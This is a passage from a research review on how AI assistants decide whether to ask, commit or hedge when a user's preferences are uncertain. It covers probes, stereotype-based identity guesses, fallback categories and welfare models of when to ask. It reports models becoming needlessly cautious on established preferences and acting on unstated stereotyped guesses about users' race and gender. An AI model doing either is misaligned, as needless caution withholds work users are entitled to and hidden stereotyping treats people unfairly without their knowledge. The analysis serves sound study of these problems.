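The researchers tried five ways to improve the replies without retraining the models. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable replies, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on when to use each strategy | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| A summary stating which preferences are uncertain | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
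| A request to reason step by step | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
| Worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Writing five replies and keeping the best | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Most of the gains came with losses on established preferences, where the models became needlessly cautious. Picking the highest-scoring of five replies made almost no difference (last row), which suggests that a model rarely varies its strategy. The most surprising result is that telling a model a preference was uncertain had hardly any effect (second row), although telling it to hedge or confirm worked more than 90% of the time. The models can carry out a strategy, but they don't conclude from a preference being uncertain that they should check. None of the five prompts gave a model both the rule and the state of the preference, a combination that would have come close to naming the strategy.

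The researchers found something similar inside four open models. Probes could identify the state of the evidence from a model's activations 80.5% of the time (33.3% by chance) and the strategy of the coming reply 70% of the time (20% by chance). But the two directions in the activations were almost unrelated, and removing or strengthening the direction for the state of the evidence barely changed what the models did. A high probe score may mean only that the information is in the text, as Garg's word counts showed for demographic probes. The intervention is therefore better evidence of whether the models were using the information, and its weak effect suggests they were not.

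The researchers then trained the four models to make that connection. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded replies for an acceptable strategy, general quality and acceptance by the simulated user. To this they added a small reward for the strategy that the model seemed to be settling on as it began to write:

$$r_{\text{Link}} = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(\cdot \mid h)\;\|\;\text{Pref}(s)\big)$$

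Here $h$ is the model's average activation over the first eight tokens of the reply, $P_\phi$ is a probe's estimate of how likely each strategy is, and $\text{Pref}(s)$ is the distribution of the annotators' choices for state $s$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the probe assigns more probability to strategies that few annotators chose. If the probe gives a probability of 1 to the model exploiting, the penalty is 2.47 for an uncertain preference (−ln 0.085) but only 0.10 for an established one. If it gives a probability of 1 to the model confirming, the penalty is 1.26 for an uncertain preference and 3.91 for an established one. The prompts had roughly made the model more cautious in every case, which can't lower the penalty for both kinds of preference.

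Across all three states, the four models chose acceptable strategies an average of 48.0% of the time before training, 55.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 65.5% with the added reward. The study's four closed models averaged 63.5% without any such training, and GPT-5.4 scored 73%. The trained models scored lower on people and conversational styles absent from their training than on held-out data resembling the training data, but the added reward cut this gap from 11.5 points to 6.5.

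The researchers trained the models partly on the same measure they used to evaluate them, although different language models did the judging in training and evaluation. The simulated users, however, accepted 48% of replies from the trained models, compared with 65% from the closed models. Small models can learn when to ask, but they may still write mediocre questions or plans.

### Guesses from stereotypes

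Models also act on guesses about who a user is, based on much weaker evidence than Beverley's statement that she liked three-star hotels. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 14,000 conversations built from templates. After an introduction, the user asks for advice six times, for example about where to buy a drink or what to eat besides a favourite food. The items mentioned are neutral in some conversations, such as water or bread, and stereotypes of a group in others, such as beer for men or miso soup for Asian people.

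The templates avoid a weakness in Chen and colleagues' conversations, where the model that wrote the dialogue mostly showed the invented users' groups through its own stereotypes. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained their probes only on introductions, which either stated the user's group or gave no information about it. So if a probe outputs "Asian" after a mention of miso soup, it can't have learned that link from its own training data.

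After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, Gemma's probe identified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when a user who had brought up stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. An assistant may act on a guess that it wouldn't state, so a developer can't find such guesses just by asking the model about the user.

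None of this shows that the guesses were too confident, because the invented users had no race to compare them with unless they stated one. Suppose that 7% of an assistant's users are of Asian descent, and that they are five times as likely as others to call miso soup a favourite (both figures are invented). One such mention raises the probability that a user is of Asian descent from 7% to about 27%. Three independent clues of the same strength would raise it to 90%, and six to over 99%. But real conversations rarely contain six such clues in a row, and the clues are seldom independent, as with the traveller's questions about the metro and the bus pass.

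A clearer fault appears when the user has said which group she belongs to. In some conversations, the user named a group at the start and then mentioned items associated with another. The models generally retained the stated group, but stereotypes still affected them, especially on gender. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations. For several kinds of user, including non-binary and white users, Gemma's probe gave the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. It's hard to think of a prior that would justify this, since a user who has said he is a man is still a man when he asks about clothing design.

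Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct the error by shifting the model's activations towards the group the user had named. When the user had named no group, shifting the activations towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. With this method, at least, it was easier to make a model assume a particular group than to make it stay undecided.

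Such guesses can affect the quality of an answer as well as its content. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier findings that models give longer and more detailed answers to users they take to be men. They also cite findings that the neighbourhoods and colleges models recommend more closely match where white users actually live and study than where black users do.

### Leaving the choice to a separate model

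If a large model guesses instead of staying undecided, a developer could give the decision to a smaller model that picks from a fixed list, with a fallback such as "Other" or "Defer" for cases the list doesn't cover. In an assistant that sorts users into groups, the fallback could trigger a question or a hedged answer. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small decision models use such an option properly, though the models sorted banking queries, other service requests and general questions rather than users.

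Each request had one correct category, and the model chose among 15 regular options and a fallback. The researchers presented every request in four versions. In two of them, the correct category had its own option. In the other two, they removed that option, so the fallback was correct. Within each pair, one version listed the categories the fallback covered, and the other said equivalently that it covered every category without its own option. A reliable model should get all four versions right. Across four models and three datasets, the share of requests where this happened ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%.

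Misunderstanding the request did not cause most of the errors. The model Intern-Decision had correctly classified 329 general questions in a separate test. On those questions, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the right category was among the options, but only 23.1% of the time when only the fallback was right and was defined as "every category without an option". With the same definition, another model, JevK5, used the fallback in only 14.8% of the cases that called for it, even though it received the correct category along with the question. With the other definition, it used the fallback in 71.1% of such cases.

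Wording can also change individual decisions while barely changing the average. On the service requests, JevK5 used the fallback correctly 57.3% of the time under one definition and 59.1% under the other, but a third of its individual choices differed. A developer who compared only the averages would not notice that rewording a rule had changed the outcome for many users.

One experiment closely resembles the choice between committing and asking. The models received estimates of how good a fast answer and a slow one would be, the extra cost of the slow one, and a weight λ for that cost. They were to defer when

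$$q_{\text{slow}} - \lambda c > q_{\text{fast}}$$

The researchers changed λ so that the right choice switched between the fast answer and deferring. No model got both choices right for any request. Two of them always chose the fast answer. When the researchers supplied the two totals already worked out, two models made no errors on these pairs, but the others still made some.

To remedy this, Xie and colleagues did the comparison in ordinary code. Intern-Decision named the category of each general question, and a program then looked up the option. This method was right both with and without the regular option for 65.8% of questions, compared with 21.0% when the model applied the exclusion rule itself. The code made no errors of its own, but it could not correct the model's wrong classifications.

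The same division of labour might work for Beverley's assistant. One component would estimate the state of the evidence, a program would choose the strategy, and the language model would write the reply. If the first component were right 80% of the time, as the probes were, and the language model followed its instructions 94% of the time, about 75% of replies would use an acceptable strategy, plus some that were right by luck. That would be higher than the 65.5% the small models reached through training, but it is a rough estimate because the researchers did not build such a system.

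### When committing is right

The benchmark makes acting on the likeliest guess look worse than it would in ordinary use. Only 23% of its turns concern an established preference, because the researchers wanted to study uncertainty. If 90% of relevant preferences in daily use were established and 10% uncertain, an assistant that always acted on them would give annotators' favorite reply about 82% of the time, and without delay. Asking a needless question is also a failure. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks for underground Polish indie music, and the assistant delays her listening by asking which subgenre she has in mind.

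A wrong guess is also easy to correct when the user can see what the assistant assumed. A Lisbon plan full of hostels shows the traveller that the assistant assumed she was on a budget. If she isn't, she can reply "somewhere nicer, please", having lost perhaps a minute, and the assistant learns what it would have learned by asking. This is a good reason to act on a guess about tastes such as hotels, food and music, even at moderate confidence, as long as the first answer has no lasting consequences.

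Acting on the likeliest guess fails when the user can't see the assumption. A woman who gets a shorter answer than a man would have received has no way to notice, and neither does a student whose list of colleges reflects a guess about her race. Nobody complains, so the assistant gets no evidence that it was wrong. Even a 99% certain guess about the student's race would be a poor reason to leave a college off the list when her grades and interests were available. The payoff tables used so far don't capture this problem because they include only how well an answer suits the user's group, not how the assistant arrived at it.

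Neplenbroek and colleagues accept that personalisation based on inference can benefit users but argue that it should not rest on stereotypes alone. They want users to know when a model has inferred their identity and to control whether that affects the answer. In practice, the assistant could act on what the user has said about the task and keep guesses about race, gender or religion out of the answer unless they matter to the request. In most cases the answer would be little worse, since the user's mention of miso soup, for example, is already enough to recommend a restaurant.

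Developers' written rules address the problem differently. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec advises the assistant to ask, where appropriate, when an action depends on assumptions about intent. It treats wrong assumptions separately from mistakes in carrying out a task the assistant has understood, such as giving an incorrect dose of a medicine. Better medical knowledge would prevent the wrong dose, but it wouldn't help an assistant that had misjudged who was asking. The main changes OpenAI lists for its August 2026 update concern teenagers, unsupported premises and the model's own limits, not assumptions about intent.

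Anthropic's guidance for Claude suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best across all of them. Suppose that 1,000 people each mention miso soup once and then ask for a story about a festival from their culture. On the invented figures above, about 270 are of Asian descent, and many of them have no connection to Korea. A story about K-pop would suit only a small minority, and most of the others would see that the assistant had made up a background for them. Asking which culture they mean would take a few seconds of each person's time.

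For a single user with known payoffs, the two approaches give the same result, because each group's share of the imagined senders is the probability that the user belongs to it. Thinking about all the senders helps by turning a small risk for one user into a definite number of people who will get the wrong answer. It also allows an option that OpenAI's rule doesn't mention, which is to give a single answer that works for everyone without asking a clarifying question. But it depends on imagining the senders accurately, and a model that associates technical topics with men will imagine mostly men asking about Linux.

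Written rules also describe what developers intend, which can differ from what their models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. Yet when a preference was uncertain, 38% of GPT-5.4's replies and 55% of those from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did not consist mainly of a question, a check or a set of options.

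## A two-group model of when to ask, when to commit and when to mix

OpenAI's rule tells the assistant to ask where appropriate, and Anthropic's guidance tells it to imagine everyone who might be writing, but neither gives a way to calculate when a question is worth asking. Park and colleagues do this calculation for a simplified world with two groups. A plan consists of n yes-or-no features, such as whether to book a private guide or an expensive dinner. A share α of users belongs to one group and 1 − α to the other, and the two groups typically want the opposite on every feature. As before, an individual user differs from their group's typical preference on each feature with probability p.

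The assistant knows n, α and p but nothing about the particular user. It can ask about k of the features, and the plan then follows her replies on those. It has to guess the other n − k. If B of the guesses are wrong, her utility is

$$U(k,B) = n - k - B$$

A question therefore takes away one point, the same as a wrong feature. Asking about the private guide ensures that the plan is right about the guide, but the user loses the point she gains because she has to answer the question. The question is worthwhile only if her answer also improves the guesses about everything else.

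### Two groups of equal size

In an example with ten features, p = 0.1 and two equal groups, an assistant that asks nothing gets half the features right on average whatever plan it chooses, so the expected utility is 5.

Suppose the assistant asks about the guide, and the traveller wants one. She is then a luxury traveller with probability 0.9. Any other luxury feature suits her with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because she may be a luxury traveller with the typical wish or a budget traveller with an untypical one. The assistant expects to make 9 × 0.18 = 1.62 wrong guesses, so the expected utility is 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38.

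Asking one question is best. A second question lowers utility by another point without making the assistant's guess more accurate. If the two replies agree, the assistant does what it would have done after the first. If they conflict, the groups are equally likely again, and the assistant can do no better than follow the first reply. The error rate therefore stays at 18%, and expected utility falls to 10 − 2 − 8 × 0.18 = 6.56. A third question can break a tie, which lowers the error rate to about 12%, but expected utility falls further, to 6.14.

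Noisier preferences make questions less useful because a reply is weaker evidence of the user's group, and the group is weaker evidence of her other wishes. In this example, asking stops being worthwhile once p reaches one third.

### A small group goes unasked

If 90% of users belong to the majority, the assistant can commit to the majority's plan without asking and get 82% of features right, for an expected utility of 8.2. Asking one question first lowers this to 7.38. Even a reply typical of the minority only makes the two groups equally likely, so it can't improve the guesses. An assistant that maximises expected utility therefore asks nothing. Its expected score is 9 points for a majority user and 1 for a minority user.

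If the assistant asked one question anyway and followed the reply, every user's expected score would be 7.38. Each member of the minority would gain 6.38 points and each member of the majority would lose 1.62, but the majority is nine times as large, so the total would fall. With these values of n and p, asking raises the total only when the majority is smaller than about 80%. The assistant would therefore ask the Lisbon travellers, who split 70% to 30%.

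It is easy to work out how small a group has to be before the assistant ignores it. Without noise, one question identifies the group for certain and gives everybody n − 1 points, while committing to the majority gives nα on average. Asking is better only if

$$n(1-\alpha) > 1$$

Asking a question can be worthwhile only if the plan has more than ten features when the minority group makes up 10% of users, or more than a hundred when it makes up 1%. Below that limit, asking isn't worthwhile at any noise level. Longer plans can justify more questions. With 30 features, a 90% majority and p = 0.05, the expected utility is 25.8 with no question, 26.2 with one and 26.3 with two. Park and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility systematically under-serves minority users, even when the noise is low.

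### Giving more weight to users who do badly

To correct this, they replace the average with a welfare function that has one parameter, γ, for aversion to inequality:

$$W(k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{users}} U^{\,1-\gamma}\Big]$$

At γ = 0 this is total utility. As γ approaches 1, it ranks options by the product of everyone's utilities, and as γ grows without limit, it approaches maximin. A small gain to a user with utility $U$ counts in proportion to $U^{-\gamma}$, so at γ = 2 it counts 81 times as much for a user with 1 point as for one with 9.

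The formula breaks down when γ is 1 or more and somebody scores zero. In one proof, Park and colleagues avoid this by adding one point to every utility, which they say loses no generality. That is true in the limit they study, but at moderate γ the extra point reduces the ratio from 81 to 25, so the same γ expresses a milder aversion to inequality. The calculations below for γ = 2 include the extra point.

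If the two groups are the same size and the assistant doesn't ask a question, a plan made entirely of luxury features gives half the users about 9 points and the other half about 1. A plan with five features for each group gives everybody about 5. Both plans have the same average, so any aversion to inequality favours the mixture. When the groups are unequal, every feature switched to the minority's taste takes 0.8 points from each member of the majority and gives 0.8 to each member of the minority. With a 90% majority, each switch lowers the average, so it is a bad choice at γ = 0. At γ = 2, the best plan without a question has two features for the minority and eight for the majority, which gives minority users an expected 2.6 points and majority users 7.4.

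Flipping a coin between the all-budget and all-luxury plans doesn't help here. It would also give every user an expected 5 points when the groups are equal, but the formula applies to the utility each user ends up with, and half of them still end up with about 1. The welfare of a random choice is the average of the welfare of the plans it might select, so it can't be higher than the best plan's.

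Some economists would judge the coin flip by the chances it gives people. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* discusses an example from the 1960s in which a parent strictly prefers flipping a coin to decide which of two people gets an indivisible good. On that view, giving both groups an equal chance has value in itself. The earlier policy of occasionally sending the luxury plan at random similarly looked attractive because it raised what the worse-off group could expect.

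Another drawback of judging only final results, according to *Assessing risky social situations*, is that this kind of formula can override people's own attitudes to risk even when no inequality could result. Suppose an outdoor plan is worth 10 points to each traveller in sunshine and 2 in rain, a museum plan is worth 5 in either, and sunshine and rain are equally likely. Every traveller prefers the outdoor plan, and they all get the same weather, so nobody can end up worse off than anyone else. At γ = 2, the assistant would still choose the museum plan. A high γ makes the assistant more cautious on each user's behalf as well as fairer between users, and a developer may want only the fairness.

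### Why questions first increase and then disappear

The table gives results for ten features and p = 0.1. For γ = 2, each figure is the score that would produce the same welfare if every user got that score, assuming the assistant always makes the best plan for that γ.

| Questions | Equal groups, γ = 0 | Equal groups, γ = 2 | 90% majority, γ = 0 | 90% majority, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.84 | **8.20** | 6.21 |
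| 1 | **7.38** | 5.60 | 7.38 | **6.67** |
| 2 | 6.56 | **5.95** | 7.02 | 6.37 |
| 3 | 6.14 | 5.58 | 6.14 | 5.87 |

When γ rises from 0 to 2, the best number of questions for equal groups rises from one to two. At γ = 0, the second question is useless because the assistant can do no better than follow the first reply when the two conflict. At γ = 2, it can do better by dividing the remaining eight features equally between the groups. With a 90% majority, the best number of questions rises from none to one. The assistant then serves the majority throughout if the reply is typical of the majority, and mixes otherwise.

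At very high γ, only the share of users who score zero matters. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 sets of wishes. If the assistant asks nothing, only users whose wishes are the exact opposite of its plan score zero. With equal groups, it can choose a half-and-half plan, whose exact opposite is also half-and-half and therefore rare, at about 6 users in a million. If it asks one question, it needs a plan for each reply, and some users who gave that reply will want the opposite on all nine remaining features. They score zero because they lose the tenth point to the question. This doubles the share of users who score zero to about 12 in a million, and each further question at least doubles it again, so the assistant stops asking.

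Group sizes hardly matter in this limit. Even with a 90% majority, the best plan without asking a question gives the majority only five or six of the ten features. If the assistant asks four questions, each additional reply in favour of luxury moves one guessed feature from budget to luxury, whereas at γ = 0, three such replies would lead to the same guesses as four.

Park and colleagues' calculations also show this rise and fall. With 25 features, equal groups and p = 0.1, the best number of questions is four at γ = 2, six at γ = 5 and two at γ = 10. The variety of the assistant's plans, measured by entropy (how unpredictable the plan is before the user replies), also rises from 1.23 to 2.42 and then falls to 1.50. A developer therefore can't rely on a high γ to avoid giving everyone similar answers.

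The fall to zero is a poor argument against asking questions. It depends on treating a difference of 6 users in a million as more important than everything that happens to the rest. It also requires questions to be so burdensome that asking a user about everything leaves them with no net benefit.

### Ten kinds of sushi

In their experiment, Park and colleagues used a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, with no ties (PrefLib, *Sushi Data (00014)*, 2014). They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. The assistant used a decision tree to ask first about the kinds whose replies were most informative, then filled in the rest with the most likely values given the replies. Park and colleagues lowered the penalty for each question to 0.3 points, so the utility was 10 − 0.3k − B.

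At γ = 0, asking one or two questions was no better than asking none, and asking four was best. Four remained best at low γ, but the best number rose to nine at γ = 5 and to all ten at γ = 10.

Park and colleagues attribute the difference from their theory to the smaller penalty for asking. In the theory, asking about every feature leaves everyone with zero, the worst possible score, whereas here it leaves everyone with 7 points and no inequality. They conclude that as γ increases without limit, asking more questions is always better.

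Arithmetic doesn't support that conclusion. Everybody likes exactly two of the ten kinds, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" ten times would give every user 8 points. That treats users as equally as asking all ten questions does, and gives each of them one more point. The tenth question is also unnecessary, because the last kind is liked only if the first nine replies include just one liked kind. Stopping at nine would give every user 7.3 points.

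An assistant that could choose its guesses would therefore never ask all ten questions, whatever the value of γ. With γ high enough, it would ask none, as in the theory, because any question leaves somebody below 8 points. The experiment instead filled in the most likely values at every γ, although under the theory the guesses should change with γ too. The preference for ten questions probably results partly from how the experiment made its predictions.

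The sushi assistant that answers "none of them" scores 8 because correctly rejecting a kind the user dislikes counts as much as correctly identifying one she likes. Users wouldn't want such an assistant. A developer who wanted useful recommendations would have to give more weight to the liked kinds, which would change the best number of questions again.

The values of γ that produced nine and ten questions are also very high. At γ = 10, a small gain to a user with 6 points counts about 58 times as much as the same gain to a user with 9. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimates inequality aversion among people in the UK at between 0.17 for widowed respondents and 0.55 for those aged 18 to 34. The survey wasn't about AI assistants, so the comparison is loose. But if γ were about 0.5, four questions would probably remain best for the sushi. In the example with a 90% majority,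 this ordinary level of concern about inequality would be too low to justify a question, so the assistant would still serve only the majority.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Several of the paper's formal claims are only that some case exists, and Park and colleagues prove them by pointing to computed plots. Two are easy to confirm by hand. With equal groups and no noise, asking one question gives n − 1 points and asking none gives n/2, so asking is better whenever there are more than two features. The limit n(1 − α) > 1 confirms the second claim, that some plans are too short for any question to be worthwhile. The proof that the best number of questions rises and then falls is weaker, because it relies on a plot for three features in which the number only falls, from one to zero. The figures for 25 features and the table above do show both a rise and a fall, but only for particular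 values of n and p, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

The assumption that the assistant knows the group shares matters more in practice. Suppose it believes that 90% of users belong to one group when the groups are really equal. It asks nothing, and users average 5 points instead of 7.38. If it believes the groups are equal when 90% of users belong to one, it asks one needless question and users average 7.38 points instead of 8.2. Overestimating the majority loses nearly three times as many points, and the assistant doesn't discover its mistake because it never asks the question that would reveal the minority. Park and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have incomplete or biased data about what people want.

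The two-group model assumes that the user can't object to the plan. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) studies a similar trade-off in which users decide how much to tell the AI. Those with common tastes accept the default answer, those with less common tastes explain what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do the task themselves. The users whose results are furthest from their own taste are in the middle group, because the default fits them badly but their tastes aren't unusual enough for them to go without the AI. A luxury traveller who got a budget plan could also ask for another, and would then lose less than the 1-point score suggests. But the paper assumes that users already know how to do the task. A traveller who has never been to Lisbon may not notice what the plan has left out, so she depends more on the assistant to ask.

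Whether the assistant asks questions when the minority is small depends most on how many points each question subtracts. If each question subtracted 0.3 points, as in the sushi experiment, an assistant with ten features, p = 0.1 and a 90% majority would ask two questions even at γ = 0. The average score would rise from 8.20 to 8.42. The minority's expected score would rise from 1 to 7.4, while the majority's would fall only from 9 to 8.5. Making questions easier to answer could therefore help the minority more than a moderate aversion to inequality would, and it would not require agreement on how to weigh the groups' interests against each other.

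It is also unrealistic to assume that a question burdens every user equally. Park and colleagues note that the burden varies with the user's circumstances and with how specific the question is, and a question may not be a burden at all. In an experiment with 180 people and six everyday decisions, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that clarifying questions made participants feel better understood and more satisfied. But they also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that violated requirements they had stated. They were especially likely to accept a violation in the part of the decision the question was about. The two-group model assumes that the assistant always gets a feature right after asking about it. If it can still get the feature wrong, asking has a drawback that users won't report, because they are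 less likely to notice the mistake.

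## Choosing which question to ask a new user

In Park and colleagues' two-group model, it doesn't matter which feature the assistant asks about first, because every reply reveals the user's group equally well. In practice, some questions reveal more than others. The assistant learns a good deal by asking the Lisbon traveller whether she wants a private guide, but almost nothing by asking whether she wants to see the castle, because nearly everyone does.

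The usual way to rank questions is by expected information gain, which is how much a reply should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the user. That uncertainty is the entropy of the group probabilities, in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

With two groups, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and zero when the assistant is certain. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the possible replies $r$:

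$$IG(q) = H(p) - \sum_r P(r)\,H(p \mid r)$$

Statisticians also call this the mutual information between the reply and the group.

### Informative questions that don't change the answer

Suppose the traveller has said nothing yet, so the probability of "budget" is 70% and the entropy is 0.88 bits. The table compares three yes-or-no questions. The payoffs come from the earlier Lisbon example, and the shares of travellers who would say yes are invented.

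| Question | Budget travellers who say yes | Luxury travellers who say yes | P(budget) after yes / no | Information gain (bits) | Gain in expected payoff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bed in a dormitory? | 35% | 0% | 100% / 60% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Near good restaurants? | 20% | 40% | 54% / 76% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A private guide? | 10% | 60% | 28% / 84% | 0.19 | 0.63 |

About 24.5% of travellers would say yes to the dormitory, which leaves no uncertainty about their group, and 75.5% would say no, which leaves 0.97 bits. The uncertainty left after the question averages 0.73 bits, which is 0.15 bits less than before. But the question doesn't help the assistant choose a plan, because the probability of "budget" stays above the 57% threshold after either reply.

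The restaurant question gives only a fifth as much information, but it can change the plan, because a "yes" lowers the probability to 54% and makes the spread the slightly better plan. The guide question ranks first on both measures, but an assistant choosing between the other two by information gain would pick the useless one.

Information gain also depends on how the developer has divided users into groups. If budget travellers are split into students, families and pensioners, as in the earlier example, and luxury travellers come equally from the same three stages of life, a question about stage of life would gain 1.1 bits. A truthful reply to "budget or luxury?" would gain less, 0.88 bits, even though the stage-of-life question leaves the probability of "budget" unchanged at 70%.

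Finally, the calculation uses the assistant's own probabilities, so an assistant that is wrongly certain will find no reason to ask a question. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, address a similar problem in building training data, where people label some comparisons and an AI model labels the rest. They look for labels that are probably wrong by comparing the model's predictions with those of several other models. If the model gives a preference a probability of 90% and the others average 30%, its expected Brier score, which is higher for worse predictions, is 0.57. A prediction of 50% always scores 0.25, but ranking by entropy would send that comparison to a person first. In tests with synthetic preferences, models trained on labels chosen by Ding and colleagues' method, which can also give extra weight to poorly represented people, predicted preferences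 better than models trained on labels chosen by entropy.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, brought this way of choosing questions into the training of reward models, which score possible answers. They took the selection rule from earlier research on learning from human feedback, much of it with robots. Their own contribution, variational preference learning (VPL), is a reward model that also receives a description of the user. The description is a latent vector z, a list of numbers whose meaning nobody sets in advance. It works in three steps:

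1. The user compares a few pairs of answers. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
2. An encoder, a small neural network, combines the user's comparisons into a Gaussian distribution over z. Comparisons that reveal little about the user should produce a wide Gaussian.
3. The reward model takes a new answer together with a z drawn from that Gaussian, and returns a score r.

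The difference between two scores gives the probability that this user prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(A,z)-r(B,z)]}}$$

For example, a difference of 2 means a probability of 88%. The Gaussian replaces the group probabilities and doesn't require a list of groups. A developer can still find groups afterwards if users' vectors form clusters.

The researchers train the encoder and the reward model together, on comparisons from many users, to maximise

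$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log P(y \mid A, B, z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $D_h$ is the set of comparisons from user $h$, $q$ is the encoder's Gaussian, $y$ is the user's choice and $p(z)$ is a prior shared by all users. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second, weighted by β, penalises the encoder for moving far from the prior, so the encoder should become specific about a user only when that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

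Poddar and colleagues choose questions for new users by sampling many sets of two to eight comparisons. For each set, they compute the Gaussian the encoder would produce from every possible pattern of replies (256 for eight comparisons). They keep the set with the highest mutual information between the replies and z. This calculation treats all patterns of replies as equally likely, so it overrates questions like the one about the dormitory, where few users give the revealing reply. It also runs only once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions regardless of their earlier replies.

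### Simulated robots and simulated readers

Poddar and colleagues tested the choice of questions on simulated control tasks in which a robot had to work out what an invented user wanted, such as which spot to reach in a maze or where to put a bowl. A single reward model for all users averaged their preferences, which led the robot to a wrong goal in the maze. With their method, VPL, the robot reached the right goal about as often as a system given the user's goal. In the main text, selected questions did as well as random ones with half as many queries. An appendix reports a larger reduction, with about two selected questions doing as well as about eight random ones.

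In one task, a robot tidying a kitchen had to find out whether its user sorted things by material or by function. Some objects go in the same place either way, so asking about them reveals nothing. When the robot chose its questions at random, it needed more of them to be sure of including a useful one.

In the language tests, the encoder received randomly drawn comparisons, so they cover only the inference. The Pets dataset has two kinds of invented user, who differ only in whether they prefer cats or dogs. The other datasets use ratings from the public UltraFeedback dataset to create users who each care about a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

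| Dataset and model | One reward for everyone | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user (Llama-2-7B) | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four kinds of user (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With two kinds of user, a single reward has to score about 50%, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the two kinds disagree. For the same reason, any one comparison would identify the user if the model correctly judged which answer was more helpful and which more honest. VPL's errors probably come from misjudging the answers, so better questions would not help much. The results also held up against careless replies. VPL still beat the single reward when the researchers reversed a quarter of each user's choices, and it did no worse than the single reward when they reversed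 half, which removes all information.

The researchers set β to zero for the UltraFeedback tests. Nothing at that setting keeps the encoder from becoming overconfident, so there is little reason to treat the width of its Gaussian as a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

### When the encoder ignores the replies

Two years later, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL can stop using the user vector, a failure known as posterior collapse. On the UltraFeedback data, the different kinds of user merged into one cluster, whereas a plot by Poddar and colleagues had shown two separate clusters for GPT-2. The model used seems to matter, since on Pets, Llama-3.2-3B kept the two kinds of user apart but Llama-3.1-8B did not.

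Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the reward model again ends up with one reward for everybody. Replies are noisy and hard to compress, so the vector is unreliable early in training and the model learns to ignore it. The model also receives the full text of each answer, which is enough to predict many choices without knowing who made them.

They detect collapse by reversing all of a user's choices, as if she had the opposite tastes, and running the encoder again. In a working model, the mean of the Gaussian flips its sign and the variance stays the same, whereas in a collapsed model neither changes. They report that their remedy, which includes training the encoder to flip the mean and keep the variance, reduces collapse and improves predictions.

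Collapse would also make the choice of questions arbitrary. If the encoder outputs the same Gaussian whatever the user replies, every question has an expected information gain of about zero. A developer should therefore run the reversal test before trusting a ranking of questions.

With real users, VPL's advantage was much smaller than in its first language tests. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested it on people's choices between chatbot answers in two public collections. It predicted 55% to 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena, with a margin of error of almost six points, and 58% on PRISM; guessing would give 50%. The cases were hard because Ryan and colleagues kept only comparisons on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. On PRISM, VPL scored higher than the two other personalised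 reward models they tested. People had already made these comparisons, so the benchmark can't show whether better questions would have helped.

### Learning which preferences go together

Bose and colleagues' system asks users about named criteria, such as conversational tone or worked examples, instead of having them compare whole answers. It is trained on complete profiles, which record what many users want on every criterion, so it can learn, for example, that people who like detail often like worked examples too. It predicts a user's preference on each criterion with a separate linear regression, whose inputs are whether she has been asked about each of the 14 other criteria in use for the task and what she replied. The system has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the competing language models.

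The system adds each of a new user's replies to its inputs, which changes its predictions for everything it hasn't asked about, without retraining. In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. The system first asks both about a conversational tone. One strongly wants it and the other strongly dislikes it, so the system next asks the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions. When two users gave different replies, their next questions differed 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset.

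On all four datasets, the regression did better than Bose and colleagues' version with a fixed set of user types. Sorting users into types first apparently discards some information about how one preference relates to another.

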